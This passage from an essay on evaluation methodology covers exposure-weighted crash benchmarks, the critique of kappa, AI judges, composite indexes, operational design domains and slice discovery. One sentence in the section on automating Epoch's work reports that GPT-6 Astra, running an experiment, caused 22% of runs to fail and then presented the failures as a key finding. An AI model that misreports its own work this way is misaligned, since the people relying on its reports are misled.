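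*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also from Waymo, confirmed this with finer data. It used detailed traffic counts to match location, day and time together over 127 million Waymo miles. Between midnight and 4 AM, human crash rates were two to six times the average. The full adjustment multiplied the human benchmark by between 1.41 and 1.71. Against that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 88%. These figures imply a reduction of between 69% and 75% without the adjustment, so there is a benefit even without the weights, though they noticeably change its size.

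Waymo's latest published figures can be broken down by city, and they adjust for location but not yet for time of day. The last column below is Waymo's miles multiplied by the human rate.

| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes expected at human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 180 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 553 |
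| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 167 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 56 |
| **All** | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 1,024 |

San Francisco has 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes, so it has the largest say in the overall figure. Across the other four cities the reduction is 73%. Someone deciding whether to admit robotaxis to a city like Los Angeles would do better to start from 65% than from 82%. (Austin's 84% need not contradict the IIHS result for Texas, because the two analyses count different kinds of crash over different periods.)

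### When the shares are unknown, secret or changing

Few AI evaluators have data as good as miles by map cell. If a user doesn't know what share of tasks falls under each condition, the average for the agent in the first example could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. Even rough knowledge of the shares can narrow this range a lot. If at least half the tasks take under ten minutes and at most 5% take over four hours, the average must lie between 81% and 95%. Users can calculate this range only if the developer publishes the score for each condition, not just the average.

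Sometimes the developer knows the shares but treats the usage logs as confidential. It could still publish weighted scores for a few named settings, along with rounded shares, and let an auditor check the shares against the logs. It should fix the weights before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could choose secret weights that make the system look better.

Shares also change over time. If the first user comes to trust the agent and shifts to a mix of 50/25/15/10, average success falls from 91% to about 85%, although the agent is no worse. A similar shift reversed the effect of the location adjustment for Waymo's early service in San Francisco. Its first 100,000 miles were mostly in the Sunset, a neighborhood where people crash relatively rarely, and the adjustment lowered the human benchmark. After the service spread to the busier northeast of the city, the adjustment raised it. Evaluators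 should therefore date their weights and use the same weights when comparing a new version with an old one, much as statisticians hold a basket of goods fixed to measure inflation.

Use also depends on performance, which distorts exposure weights. Gans describes workers who retreat to the tasks on which they trust the system and so never discover that it has improved on others. Similarly, if an assistant works badly in Yoruba, Yoruba speakers stop using it, the language's share of use shrinks, and the weighted average rises even though the assistant is no better. A small share may mean that few people need the system under that condition, or that people who needed it have given up.

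### Rare failures and severe ones

Weighting by exposure, even accurately, treats every failure as equally bad. Only 1.5% of human mileage is driven between midnight and 4 AM, so a mileage-weighted average gives little weight to the most dangerous hours of the day. Yet more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo calculates it avoided (189 of 359) would have happened between 8 PM and 4 AM.

One response is to weight by harm as well as frequency. Expected harm is the sum, over all conditions, of the share of use times the error rate times the harm per error. Suppose that, for the first user, a failure on a task of over four hours does 50 times as much harm as any other failure. These tasks are 2% of the work and 13% of the failures, but 88% of the harm. Raising success on the shortest tasks from 95% to 99% would lift the average by 2.8 points and cut harm by 4%, while raising success on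 the longest from 40% to 60% would lift the average by only 0.4 points but cut harm by 29%. A team guided by the average would probably work on the shortest tasks, even though improving the longest would prevent more harm.

The weakness of this method is the figure of 50, because a single harm score can depend on a number that somebody guessed. Gans also proposes weighting by stakes where they differ greatly, but people disagree about stakes far more than about frequencies. Driving researchers mostly avoid assigning a value to injuries. Instead, they report each level of severity separately and let the exposure adjustment differ between levels. In Los Angeles, Chen and colleagues found that adjusting for location raised the human benchmark by 34% for injury crashes but left it almost unchanged for serious ones. Separate reporting also has limits, because the worst outcomes are the rarest.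 Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes means about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, and the company does not yet report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

For language models, Gans similarly recommends keeping tests of serious failures out of the main average. The example is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its questions are not typical of everyday use, and averaging a bad result with dozens of other scores would hide it.

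An evaluator can report the worst condition without knowing shares or costs. "At least 65% fewer injury crashes in each of five cities" holds for any mix of those cities, so in one way it is a stronger claim than 82% fewer overall. But the worst score tends to fall as an evaluator divides the data into more conditions, partly by chance, and it can be irrelevant to a user who never meets that condition. It is most useful when reported with the condition's share. For the first user, the report would give 40% success on the longest tasks, which are 2% of the work.

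## Why did remote sensing turn against kappa, and does AI make the same mistake?

Before mapmakers settled on reporting each class separately, many of them hoped to replace overall accuracy with a better single number. Their usual choice was kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing two people who sort the same cases into categories. Even raters who label at random will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce and rescales the rest so that perfect agreement scores 1:

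κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed agreement, which for a map is its overall accuracy. E is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen estimated it by multiplying the two raters' shares for each class and adding up the products. In the notation of the area estimates above, where W is a class's share of the map and c its share of the reference labels:

E = W₁c₁ + W₂c₂ + … + Wₖcₖ

Mapmakers took up kappa in the 1980s, and the forest-clearing example shows why they liked it. The map had an overall accuracy of 94%, but a useless map that labeled every pixel "other" would have scored 93%. For the real map, E is 0.05 × 0.07 + 0.95 × 0.93, or 0.887, which gives a kappa of 0.47. For the useless map, E equals O, so kappa is zero. Kappa also came with a formula for its variance, so an analyst could test whether two maps' kappas differed by more than sampling error.

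### The case against it

Olofsson and colleagues strongly discourage kappa, first because it does not describe what a user of the map would encounter. Someone who visits a random pixel of the clearing map has a 94% chance of finding the label correct. The map's kappa of 0.47 is not the probability of anything that person could observe. Giles Foody's 2020 article *Explaining the Unsuitability of the Kappa Coefficient* goes further and calls chance agreement irrelevant to accuracy. A correct label is just as useful to a hiker if the algorithm got it by chance.

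Critics also object to kappa's model of chance. E is the accuracy of an imaginary map with labels assigned at random, but in the same proportions as the finished map. Those proportions came from the classification, so they are hardly random. In *Death to Kappa* (2011), Pontius and Millones also rejected randomness as a baseline, because mapmakers don't assign labels at random. They usually want to know whether a new map is better than last year's. Pontius had devised some variants of kappa himself in 2000, and after working with them for a decade he recommended that the profession abandon kappa and all its variants.

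The last complaint is that kappa is redundant. Maps of one region usually have similar class shares, so E varies little and kappa ranks the maps much as overall accuracy does. This complaint is a little too strong when a class is rare. The useless map above is only one point behind on accuracy but far behind on kappa, and it could easily have scored higher on accuracy. But its producer's accuracy for clearing is 0%, which shows the problem more clearly than kappa does.

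### One classifier, two kappas

Kappa also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the area that a class covers. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of a class (its sensitivity, or producer's accuracy) and correctly rejects 90% of everything else (its specificity), and someone uses it in two regions. The class covers half the land in one region and 5% in the other.

| Share of all land | Class covers 50% | Class covers 5% |
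|---|---|---|
| Class, correctly mapped | 45% | 4.5% |
| Class, missed | 5% | 0.5% |
| Other land, false alarm | 5% | 9.5% |
| Other land, correctly mapped | 45% | 85.5% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 90% | 90% |
| **Chance agreement** | 50% | 82.4% |
| **Kappa** | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| **User's accuracy of the class** | 90% | 32% |

The classifier's two error rates are the same in both regions, and so is overall accuracy, but kappa falls by almost half. On the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977, which researchers still quote, agreement goes from "substantial" to "moderate", though they admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. Foody calculated that a map with 95% overall accuracy can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900.

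The fall in kappa does reflect a real problem, because two out of three pixels mapped as the class in the second region are false alarms. But a reader cannot tell from 0.43 whether the map has too many false alarms or too many misses. A map can also have a high kappa and still do badly on a rare class. The forest-change map discussed earlier has a kappa of 0.89, which is "almost perfect" on the same scale, but it misses a quarter of the deforestation.

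Statisticians have proposed other ways to allow for chance. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, compares several of them for researchers in computational linguistics. Applied to the classifier above, they agree when the class covers half the land and diverge when it is rare:

| Statistic | Treatment of chance | Class covers 50% | Class covers 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater has their own class shares | 0.80 | 0.43 |
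| Scott's pi (two-rater Fleiss kappa) | Both raters share the average of those shares | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Bennett's version | All classes are equally likely | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Informedness | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Matthews correlation | Correlation between the two sets of labels | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Powers, who devised informedness, recommends it for most evaluations of performance because it does not change with prevalence. That makes it a good way to compare classifiers tested in different places. It would be of little use to someone about to visit the mapped sites, because two thirds of them are false alarms and an informedness of 0.80 does not show this. The share of false alarms depends on prevalence, so it cannot be calculated from a statistic that ignores prevalence.

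### Too much of a class, or the wrong places

Pontius and Millones wanted analysts to replace kappa with two simpler numbers that add up to the total error, 1 − O. Quantity disagreement is the part that arises because the map shows the wrong amount of each class. Allocation disagreement is the part that arises because it puts classes in the wrong places:

Q = ½ × (|W₁ − c₁| + |W₂ − c₂| + … + |Wₖ − cₖ|)

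A = (1 − O) − Q

With two classes, quantity disagreement is the difference between false alarms and misses, and allocation disagreement is twice the smaller of the two. In the region where the class is rare, false alarms cover 9.5% of the land and misses 0.5%, so quantity disagreement is 0.09 and allocation disagreement is 0.01. The map shows the class on 14% of the land when it covers 5%, and rearranging the labels could not fix that. The mapmaker could fix the remaining error by pairing each miss with a false alarm and swapping their labels.

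In the other region, the whole error of 0.10 is allocation. The map gets the area of the class exactly right but puts a tenth of the labels in the wrong places. A government that only wants the total area could use that map, while the map of the rare class would give it almost three times the true area. An analyst who finds large quantity disagreement can try making the classifier stricter or more lenient, whereas allocation errors usually need better images or a better algorithm.

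But quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement are both totals over the whole map, so a rare class contributes little to either. For the forest-change map, they are about 0.4% and 4.9% of the area, and readers could not detect the missed deforestation from either figure. Pontius and Millones improved on kappa as a summary of the matrix, but readers still need the accuracy of each class.

### Why kappa lasted anyway

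Kappa's defenders point out that it penalizes maps that succeed by favoring the most common class, uses all the matrix's row and column totals, and allows significance tests. Foody answers that these advantages either do not matter or are shared by simpler measures. For instance, overall accuracy also has a variance, so analysts can test whether differences in it are significant.

Habit probably did more than these arguments to keep kappa in use. Students learned it from textbooks, and authors who wanted to compare a new map with older studies that reported kappa had to report it too. Software also made it easy to calculate. Powers writes that packages such as Weka and RapidMiner offer almost every measure in use, which encourages researchers to report many statistics they do not fully understand and tempts them to emphasize the ones that favor their own system. Powers also reports that three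 earlier comparisons of kappa with correlation found no situation in which kappa was preferable.

Remote sensing still uses summary figures after the campaign against kappa. In their 2025 protocol, Tyukavina and colleagues retain overall accuracy, alongside the accuracy of each class, the error matrix and confidence intervals. They also expect local measures of map quality to start supplementing these. Overall accuracy kept its place largely because it is easy to understand as the chance that a randomly chosen pixel is classified correctly.

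### Chance correction in AI benchmarks

A language model that guesses at random on a test with four options per question scores about 25%. Some evaluators therefore subtract 25 from the raw score and divide by 75, so that guessing scores about 0% and answering every question correctly scores 100%. A raw score of 70% becomes 60%. This formula has the same form as kappa, with Bennett's assumption that all answers are equally likely.

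The objection that the chance model is unreasonable mostly doesn't apply to AI test scores, because an AI model could actually guess blindly, and the test's format determines in advance what guessing would score. The objection that the correction is redundant is fairer, because it doesn't change the ranking on any one test. The correction helps when an evaluator averages tests of different formats. A raw score of 60% becomes 20% after correction on a true-or-false test and 56% on a test with ten options, but a plain average of raw scores would treat the two as equal.

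The corrected score is still a poor measure of the performance users get. It equals the share of questions the model can answer without guessing only if all its other answers are blind guesses, and models often rule out some options first. Users also rarely give a chatbot options to choose from.

### Kappa for AI judges

Evaluators often have one language model grade the answers of another. To show that this AI judge is trustworthy, they may report its kappa with human graders. Cohen designed kappa for comparing raters, so this use is closer to its original purpose than checking a map is. But the prevalence problem still applies fully.

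Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad answers and passes 90% of good ones. If half the answers are bad, its kappa with the human graders is 0.80. With a stronger model that gives bad answers only 5% of the time, the judge's kappa drops to 0.43 even though its error rates are the same. A laboratory that accepts judges with a kappa above 0.6 would approve this one for the weaker model and reject it for the stronger. As models improve and bad answers become rarer, kappa will tend to fall for reasons unrelated to the judge.

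The matrix is more useful. Of 1,000 answers from the stronger model, the judge flags 140 as bad, but only 45 of these are, and it misses 5 other bad answers. The judge's count would put the model's failure rate at 14% instead of 5%, which is the same quantity disagreement as on the map.

In other evaluations, the judge picks the better of two answers. If the evaluator shuffles their order, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. Kappa is then about twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 80% gives a kappa of about 0.60, and reporting both adds no information. Kappa is most defensible when an evaluator uses it to compare how well the judge agrees with people and how well people agree with one another on the same answers, because prevalence is then roughly equal for both, although judges and people can make the same mistakes.

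### Composite indexes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch infers each benchmark's difficulty statistically from models that took overlapping sets of tests, and gives more weight to performance on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

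The index does not correct for chance, so the criticism of kappa's chance correction does not apply to it. The criticism that kappa is hard to interpret applies even more strongly to the index. A user cannot tell from a score of 166 what share of any kind of task a model would get right, and Epoch cautions that index values are not linearly related to benchmark accuracy. Epoch also warns that a specialized model can score low while being very capable in its own field.

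The index is a better summary when readers can see its parts. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable's 167, so a programmer choosing by overall score would have picked the model with the weaker results in programming.

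Two points may also be too small a lead to mean much. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals are three to five points wide for several leading models of 2024 and 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, two points above Lee's figure.

Every composite score also reflects a decision about what to leave out. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers eleven domains, including chip design, law and biology, where they expect the best models to matter most. They think choosing domains by their share of the economy is a mistake, and they deliberately exclude government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the most capable models, but it gives no weight to a town hall's work. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall,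 yet they describe it as bad at software engineering.

### Arena ratings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, turns visitors' votes between pairs of answers into ratings like those of chess players. On the standard chess scale, the expected share of votes for model A against model B depends only on the gap between their ratings R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. A difference in arena ratings therefore has a clearer meaning than a kappa or an index score. But the votes measure preference, and a model can win a vote when both answers are wrong.

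The mix of questions affects these ratings much as prevalence affects kappa. Suppose one model wins 70% of votes against another on coding questions but only 30% on writing questions. If voters ask equally about both, the two models tie. If 80% of questions are about coding, the first model wins 62% of votes and leads by about 85 points, although neither model has changed. Arenas can reduce the problem by publishing separate ratings for each kind of question.

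### Top of the index, below the standard at work

Epoch has also tested whether AI can do its staff's work. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. The two were also close on the index, so it was a fair guide to how they compared with each other. But their index scores did not show that both would fall well short of what Epoch expects of an employee.

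Newer models also fell short. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

The index compares models with one another, but no point on its scale marks the level an employer needs. It also weights conditions differently from the tasks. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks favor work that is easy to grade, and in October the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that required judgment. A model can therefore lead the index and still fail at work that benchmarks seldom include. Epoch's tasks are also a rough measure, because there are 11 of them and each accounts for about nine points of a plain average. A small gap between two models would therefore mean little.

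Epoch's own percentage is also an average and has some of the same faults. A model can meet the easy criteria but fail the one that matters. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so severely that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% does not mean the work is 65% automated, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task.

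### When one number is worth having

Some decisions require a single number, as when a buyer who can afford only one model must rank the candidates. Choosing the headline figure in advance also limits the temptation that Powers describes, since a developer with twenty statistics can usually find one that makes its product look good.

Tracking progress is probably the best use of an index. Individual benchmarks help little over many years, because early models fail nearly everything and later ones pass nearly everything. An index can link easy tests to hard ones through the models that took both. On Epoch's index, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. By November 2026 Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend. Most errors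 in the index could create a rise that large only if they grew steadily over time. When the method or the mix of benchmarks changes, readers need to know and the publisher has to recalculate old scores.

A ranking should include confidence intervals and the scores used to compute it, especially near the top. Improvado, a marketing software company, compared Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on three scoreboards. The models tied on one, Fable led on another with overlapping error bars, and Astra led on Epoch's index. For a quick choice, a composite score can safely rule out a model that is 20 points behind. Buyers choosing among the leaders would do better to look at the scores closest to their intended use and then try a few real tasks.

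Reports should also name the setup that produced any single score. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which models have to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. The model scored 62.7% with standard software that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. The higher score cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000.

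## How should the conditions be chosen?

Weighting a score by exposure requires choosing a list of conditions. Mapmakers divide a map into strata for two purposes, which often require different strata.

Strata can make an estimate more precise if the pixels within each one resemble one another, because a few pixels then give a good idea of the rest. Strata can also be used to report accuracy separately for each area. A ministry that wants an accuracy figure for each province needs enough sampled pixels in every province, however varied the land there is. Tyukavina and colleagues call these strata reporting regions, and their examples include countries, biomes and protected areas. The same formulas apply to both kinds of strata, and an analyst can combine them by sampling each map class within each province.

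### Sampling by the map under test

The forest-change example used the map's own classes as strata. This does not bias the result, even though the map being checked affects where the checks are made, because the map only sets each pixel's chance of selection. The analyst still picks pixels at random within each stratum, and the area weights correct for the unequal chances between strata. If the map were worthless, its classes would be arbitrary pieces of land, and the estimates would be less precise but still unbiased. The estimates would be biased if the analyst skipped some places entirely, for instance by checking only land near roads.

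AI evaluators can use the same method. Suppose a company has 100,000 logged answers and can pay experts to grade 500. It could have a cheap AI judge mark all 100,000, then draw random samples for the experts from the answers the judge passed and the answers it failed. A poor judge would make the weighted result less precise but wouldn't bias it. Buyers, however, want figures for languages or task lengths, not for "answers our judge failed", so the evaluator needs one set of strata for sampling and another for the report.

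Mapmakers also add strata where they expect omissions. The three misses in the forest-change example affected the estimate so much because they came from the two huge stable strata. Missed change usually lies at the edge of mapped change, where one pixel covers both cleared and standing forest. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore describe separately sampling a buffer around the mapped change, which may be just one pixel wide. If the buffer held 300,000 pixels and the analyst sampled 75 of them, each miss found there would represent 4,000 pixels instead of more than 19,000, so one extra miss would change the estimate much less. Misses far from any mapped change would still fall in the big strata. A team checking a safety filter could build a similar buffer from requests scoring just below the filter's threshold for blocking.

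### The operational design domain

Makers of automated cars write down the operating conditions before they test. They call this set of conditions an operational design domain, a term from J3016, the SAE International standard that defines levels of driving automation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the usual definition, which covers the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

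ISO 34503, an international standard, sets out how to write such a domain (ISO, 2023). It arranges the conditions in a hierarchy, with static attributes such as road layout and dynamic ones such as weather. It is meant mainly for cars at levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only under certain conditions, because level 5 cars have no such limits. The attributes below come from the standard, and the robotaxi is a made-up example.

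| Attribute | An invented robotaxi's domain |
|---|---|
| Road type | City streets up to 70 km/h, no motorways |
| Junctions | All except level crossings |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, no snow |
| Light | Day, and night on lit streets |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, no trams |

Engineers then derive tests from the domain. In the classification tree method, which is common in the car industry, each attribute is a branch that splits into classes, and a test case takes one class from every branch. One test might combine a lit street at night, light rain, a four-way junction and a crossing cyclist. No one can list every driving situation, so engineers aim to cover all the essential ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that a real domain is too complex for a tree. A plain tree shows which combinations are possible but not how common they are, so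 it cannot replace exposure weights.

An operational design domain is useful to a buyer or regulator because it rules out claims about conditions the company never intended the car to handle. It does not measure how well the car drives within the domain. The company also sets the limits itself, and a narrow domain makes a good safety record easier to achieve.

### From roads to agents

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI in general, arguing that general-purpose models have too many applications for anyone to assess their risks properly without a defined range of use. Two proposals from 2026 apply the idea to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through tools.

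Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe an agent's domain along five dimensions:

- the physical setting, such as layout and obstacles
- perception, such as which sensors work and how far they can see
- context, such as the time of day and who is present
- governance, such as who may authorize what
- social norms, such as privacy

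They add an "autonomy envelope", which sets how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. Their example is a care robot asked to visit three rooms. If one room is closed for a clinical procedure, the system blocks that part of the plan, but it lets the robot continue through a dim corridor at limited speed. The scheme suits a robot better than an agent that edits spreadsheets, because the physical and sensory dimensions hardly apply to spreadsheet work.

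Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Conditions drift from those under which the domain was certified, and the agent may produce previously unseen kinds of plan. Each step of a run depends on earlier steps, so statistics that assume independent trials do not apply directly. A new model requires new estimates, and the scheme does not yet cover groups of agents.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It suggests trusting a military agent only in a stated role, such as advising or planning, and drawing test scenarios from a declared range of missions. It also identifies two obstacles to adapting the approach used for driving systems. Engineers can list weather, road classes and speeds in advance, but a battlefield is hard to describe that way. Military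 systems also face an adversary who tries to create conditions the testers left out.

A scenario from Richard and colleagues shows how a sensible-looking partition can fail. An agent proposes moving two military units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other protects the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before it goes into action. A tester who groups both moves under "unit reassignment" might sample only the harmless one. Agents also choose which sources to consult, so changing one condition may also change the information the agent receives, and the tester cannot easily tell which change affected the result. Richard and colleagues infer most of these difficulties from published descriptions, not from experiments on fielded agents.

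### Deciding what counts as a condition

To work as an agent, a language model needs software, often called a harness, that supplies instructions, keeps track of earlier steps and passes the model's commands to tools. Whether the harness is part of the product or a condition of the test depends on what the evaluator is comparing.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, ask evaluators to declare a candidate boundary and a condition policy before reporting a score. The candidate boundary defines which parts are being tested. The condition policy determines whether everything outside the boundary stays fixed or varies over a list chosen in advance. Each has two options, which gives four classes of comparison.

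| | Outside conditions fixed | Outside conditions varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is the model** | Which model does better in the same harness? | Does that result hold in other harnesses or with other budgets? |
| **Candidate is the whole agent** | Which complete product does better under the same rules? | Does that result hold when the web or the budget changes? |

Suppose two models score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same harness, the gap is evidence about the models under that setup. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the gap is evidence about two products, and the better product may contain the weaker model. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the surrounding software can matter. Rewriting the instructions tests a model's robustness, but if the instructions are part of the product, rewriting them creates a different product.

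Zhu and colleagues discuss many conditions that can change an agent's score. The main ones are:

| Condition | What can vary |
|---|---|
| Harness | Instructions, planning method, what it keeps when the history gets too long |
| Tools | Which ones are available, how strictly the software reads a command, whether it repairs mistakes |
| Budget | Computing, time, number of retries |
| Web | Live, one frozen copy, or several copies from different dates |
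| Access to the model | The provider's interface, content filters, the software that runs the model |

Some conditions are easy to overlook, such as content filters and web access. A provider's filter may reject a request before it reaches the model, and a test that checks only final answers would count that as the model's failure. BrowseComp, a test of searching for hard-to-find facts online, relies on the live web, so results depend on what the search service returns that day. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed set of documents, which makes comparisons fairer but does not show how an agent copes with a changing web. An evaluator would have to run the same agent on both tests to find that out.

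Critics might object that a shared harness favors some models and holds back people who design better harnesses. Zhu and colleagues accept that no harness is neutral, and they propose ranking models and complete agents separately, so that a better harness earns credit in the agent ranking. They also concede that no finite list of variations can prove an agent robust everywhere. Their scheme defines what a comparison means, but the evaluator must still decide which conditions are worth varying.

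### Choosing groups of people

Differences between people are one of the most important sources of variation in performance, and researchers have thought about them for longer than about other conditions. A disaggregated evaluation reports performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the decisions involved in designing one, including its goal, who runs it, whether it takes place in a laboratory or in real use, which groups it compares and how it measures performance.

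The most important decision may be whether the evaluation is confirmatory or exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation tests hypotheses stated in advance and has to account for everything else that could explain a performance gap. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps and leaves a later study to confirm them. Confirmatory designs are practical only when there are few groups and few complicating factors, and Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations that compare performance across groups to be exploratory.

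A US government test of face recognition shows why other factors matter. The systems failed to match photos of Asian people more often than photos of Black or white people, but the gap may have arisen because the groups differed in how much time had passed between the two photos. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such a factor:

- **Match real use.** The evaluator uses data with the mix of people and circumstances that the system will meet. This is easy, and it shows the gaps people will experience, but not their causes.
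- **Hold it constant.** The evaluator tests everyone in good light, for example. This makes a gap easier to attribute, but it hides problems elsewhere. Poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin, and this test would miss that.
- **Vary it.** The evaluator tests every group across a range of lighting. This gives the strongest evidence but needs the most data.

Even the third method fails if two factors always occur together. If everyone with glasses appears in bad light and nobody else does, no analysis can separate the effect of the glasses from the effect of the light.

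The choice of groups also involves judgment. Researchers can observe glasses or hair length fairly directly, but race and gender are social categories, and guessing them from a photo can be inaccurate and can wrong the person. Yet these categories often matter most, because errors may add to disadvantages people already face. Barocas and colleagues recommend also reporting results for combinations of groups. The face classifier that failed on a third of women with darker skin would have looked better if its results had been reported only for women as a whole and for people with darker skin as a whole.

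Developers find this hard in practice. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, and led seven of the teams through a version of this process. The teams struggled to choose groups and measures, and privacy rules often kept them from getting data on who belonged to which group. Some relied on their own experience or considered collecting data from colleagues, who were unlikely to resemble the users. A manager on a fraud detection team said "the customer defines what is the best metric", and the customers were money-transfer companies, not the people whose payments the system might wrongly block. Ten teams are a small sample, and several of them worked on language products, but the study shows that a list of conditions can reflect the developers' own experience and the priorities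 of paying customers.

### Groups nobody defined

Sometimes no one has listed the condition that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, gave this problem its name. A label such as "collapsed lung" may cover both patients who already have a chest drain and untreated patients. A classifier could learn to look for the drain, score well on average and miss the untreated patients, who most need to be found. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. It describes three ways to find such subsets: labeling the data in more detail, having people look for patterns in the errors, and using an algorithm to group similar cases.

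Researchers have since developed many algorithms for this purpose. They call a group of test items with something in common a slice, and the search for slices where a model performs poorly slice discovery. Early methods searched the information recorded with each item, such as a patient's age or hospital. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have. Later methods group items by the model's internal representation of them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that these methods can miss failures too. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant details such as differences between scanners, so a problem caused by the scanner may barely show in the representation.

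More recent methods examine language models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for narrow kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, because evaluators can seldom guess the relevant groups in advance. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), an algorithm chooses which errors to show a person, who says whether they belong to the same slice. In a test on detecting toxic comments, the best versions identified several slices with competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available labels. That could save a lot of work, but the researchers already knew which slices were there.

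These methods can also return slices that are not weak. In a comparison of methods for images, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), a model performed slightly better on a supposedly weak slice found by the DOMINO method than on the data as a whole. *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that the number of slices an algorithm looks for strongly affects their quality, and that researchers often choose this number by rule of thumb.

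Chance is a large part of the problem, because an evaluator who checks 41 unrelated properties of the test questions at the usual 5% significance level has about an 88% probability of at least one false alarm. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) designed a check for this in *Measurement Under Selection*. They split the test questions into two parts. In the first part, they compare the error rate of questions that have a property with the error rate of the rest, then shuffle the property's labels at random to see how large a gap chance can produce. If the property's gap exceeds that threshold, they test it on the second part, where the gap must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

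They tried the check on Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test with a known difficulty built in and samples from two public benchmarks.

| | Built-in difficulty | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Correct answers | 102 | 84 | 56 |
| Properties checked | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Patterns confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a false confirmation if no pattern exists | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
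| Chance of confirming one real 15-point gap | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

The check found the built-in difficulty. The model failed on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. Five of the six confirmed patterns involve those long chains, so they are closer to one finding than five. On both public benchmarks, SliceLine, an existing search method, found groups with high error rates, but none of the properties Repantis and colleagues had chosen passed their check. Standard statistical tests gave the same answer, so the new method had no clear advantage over them.

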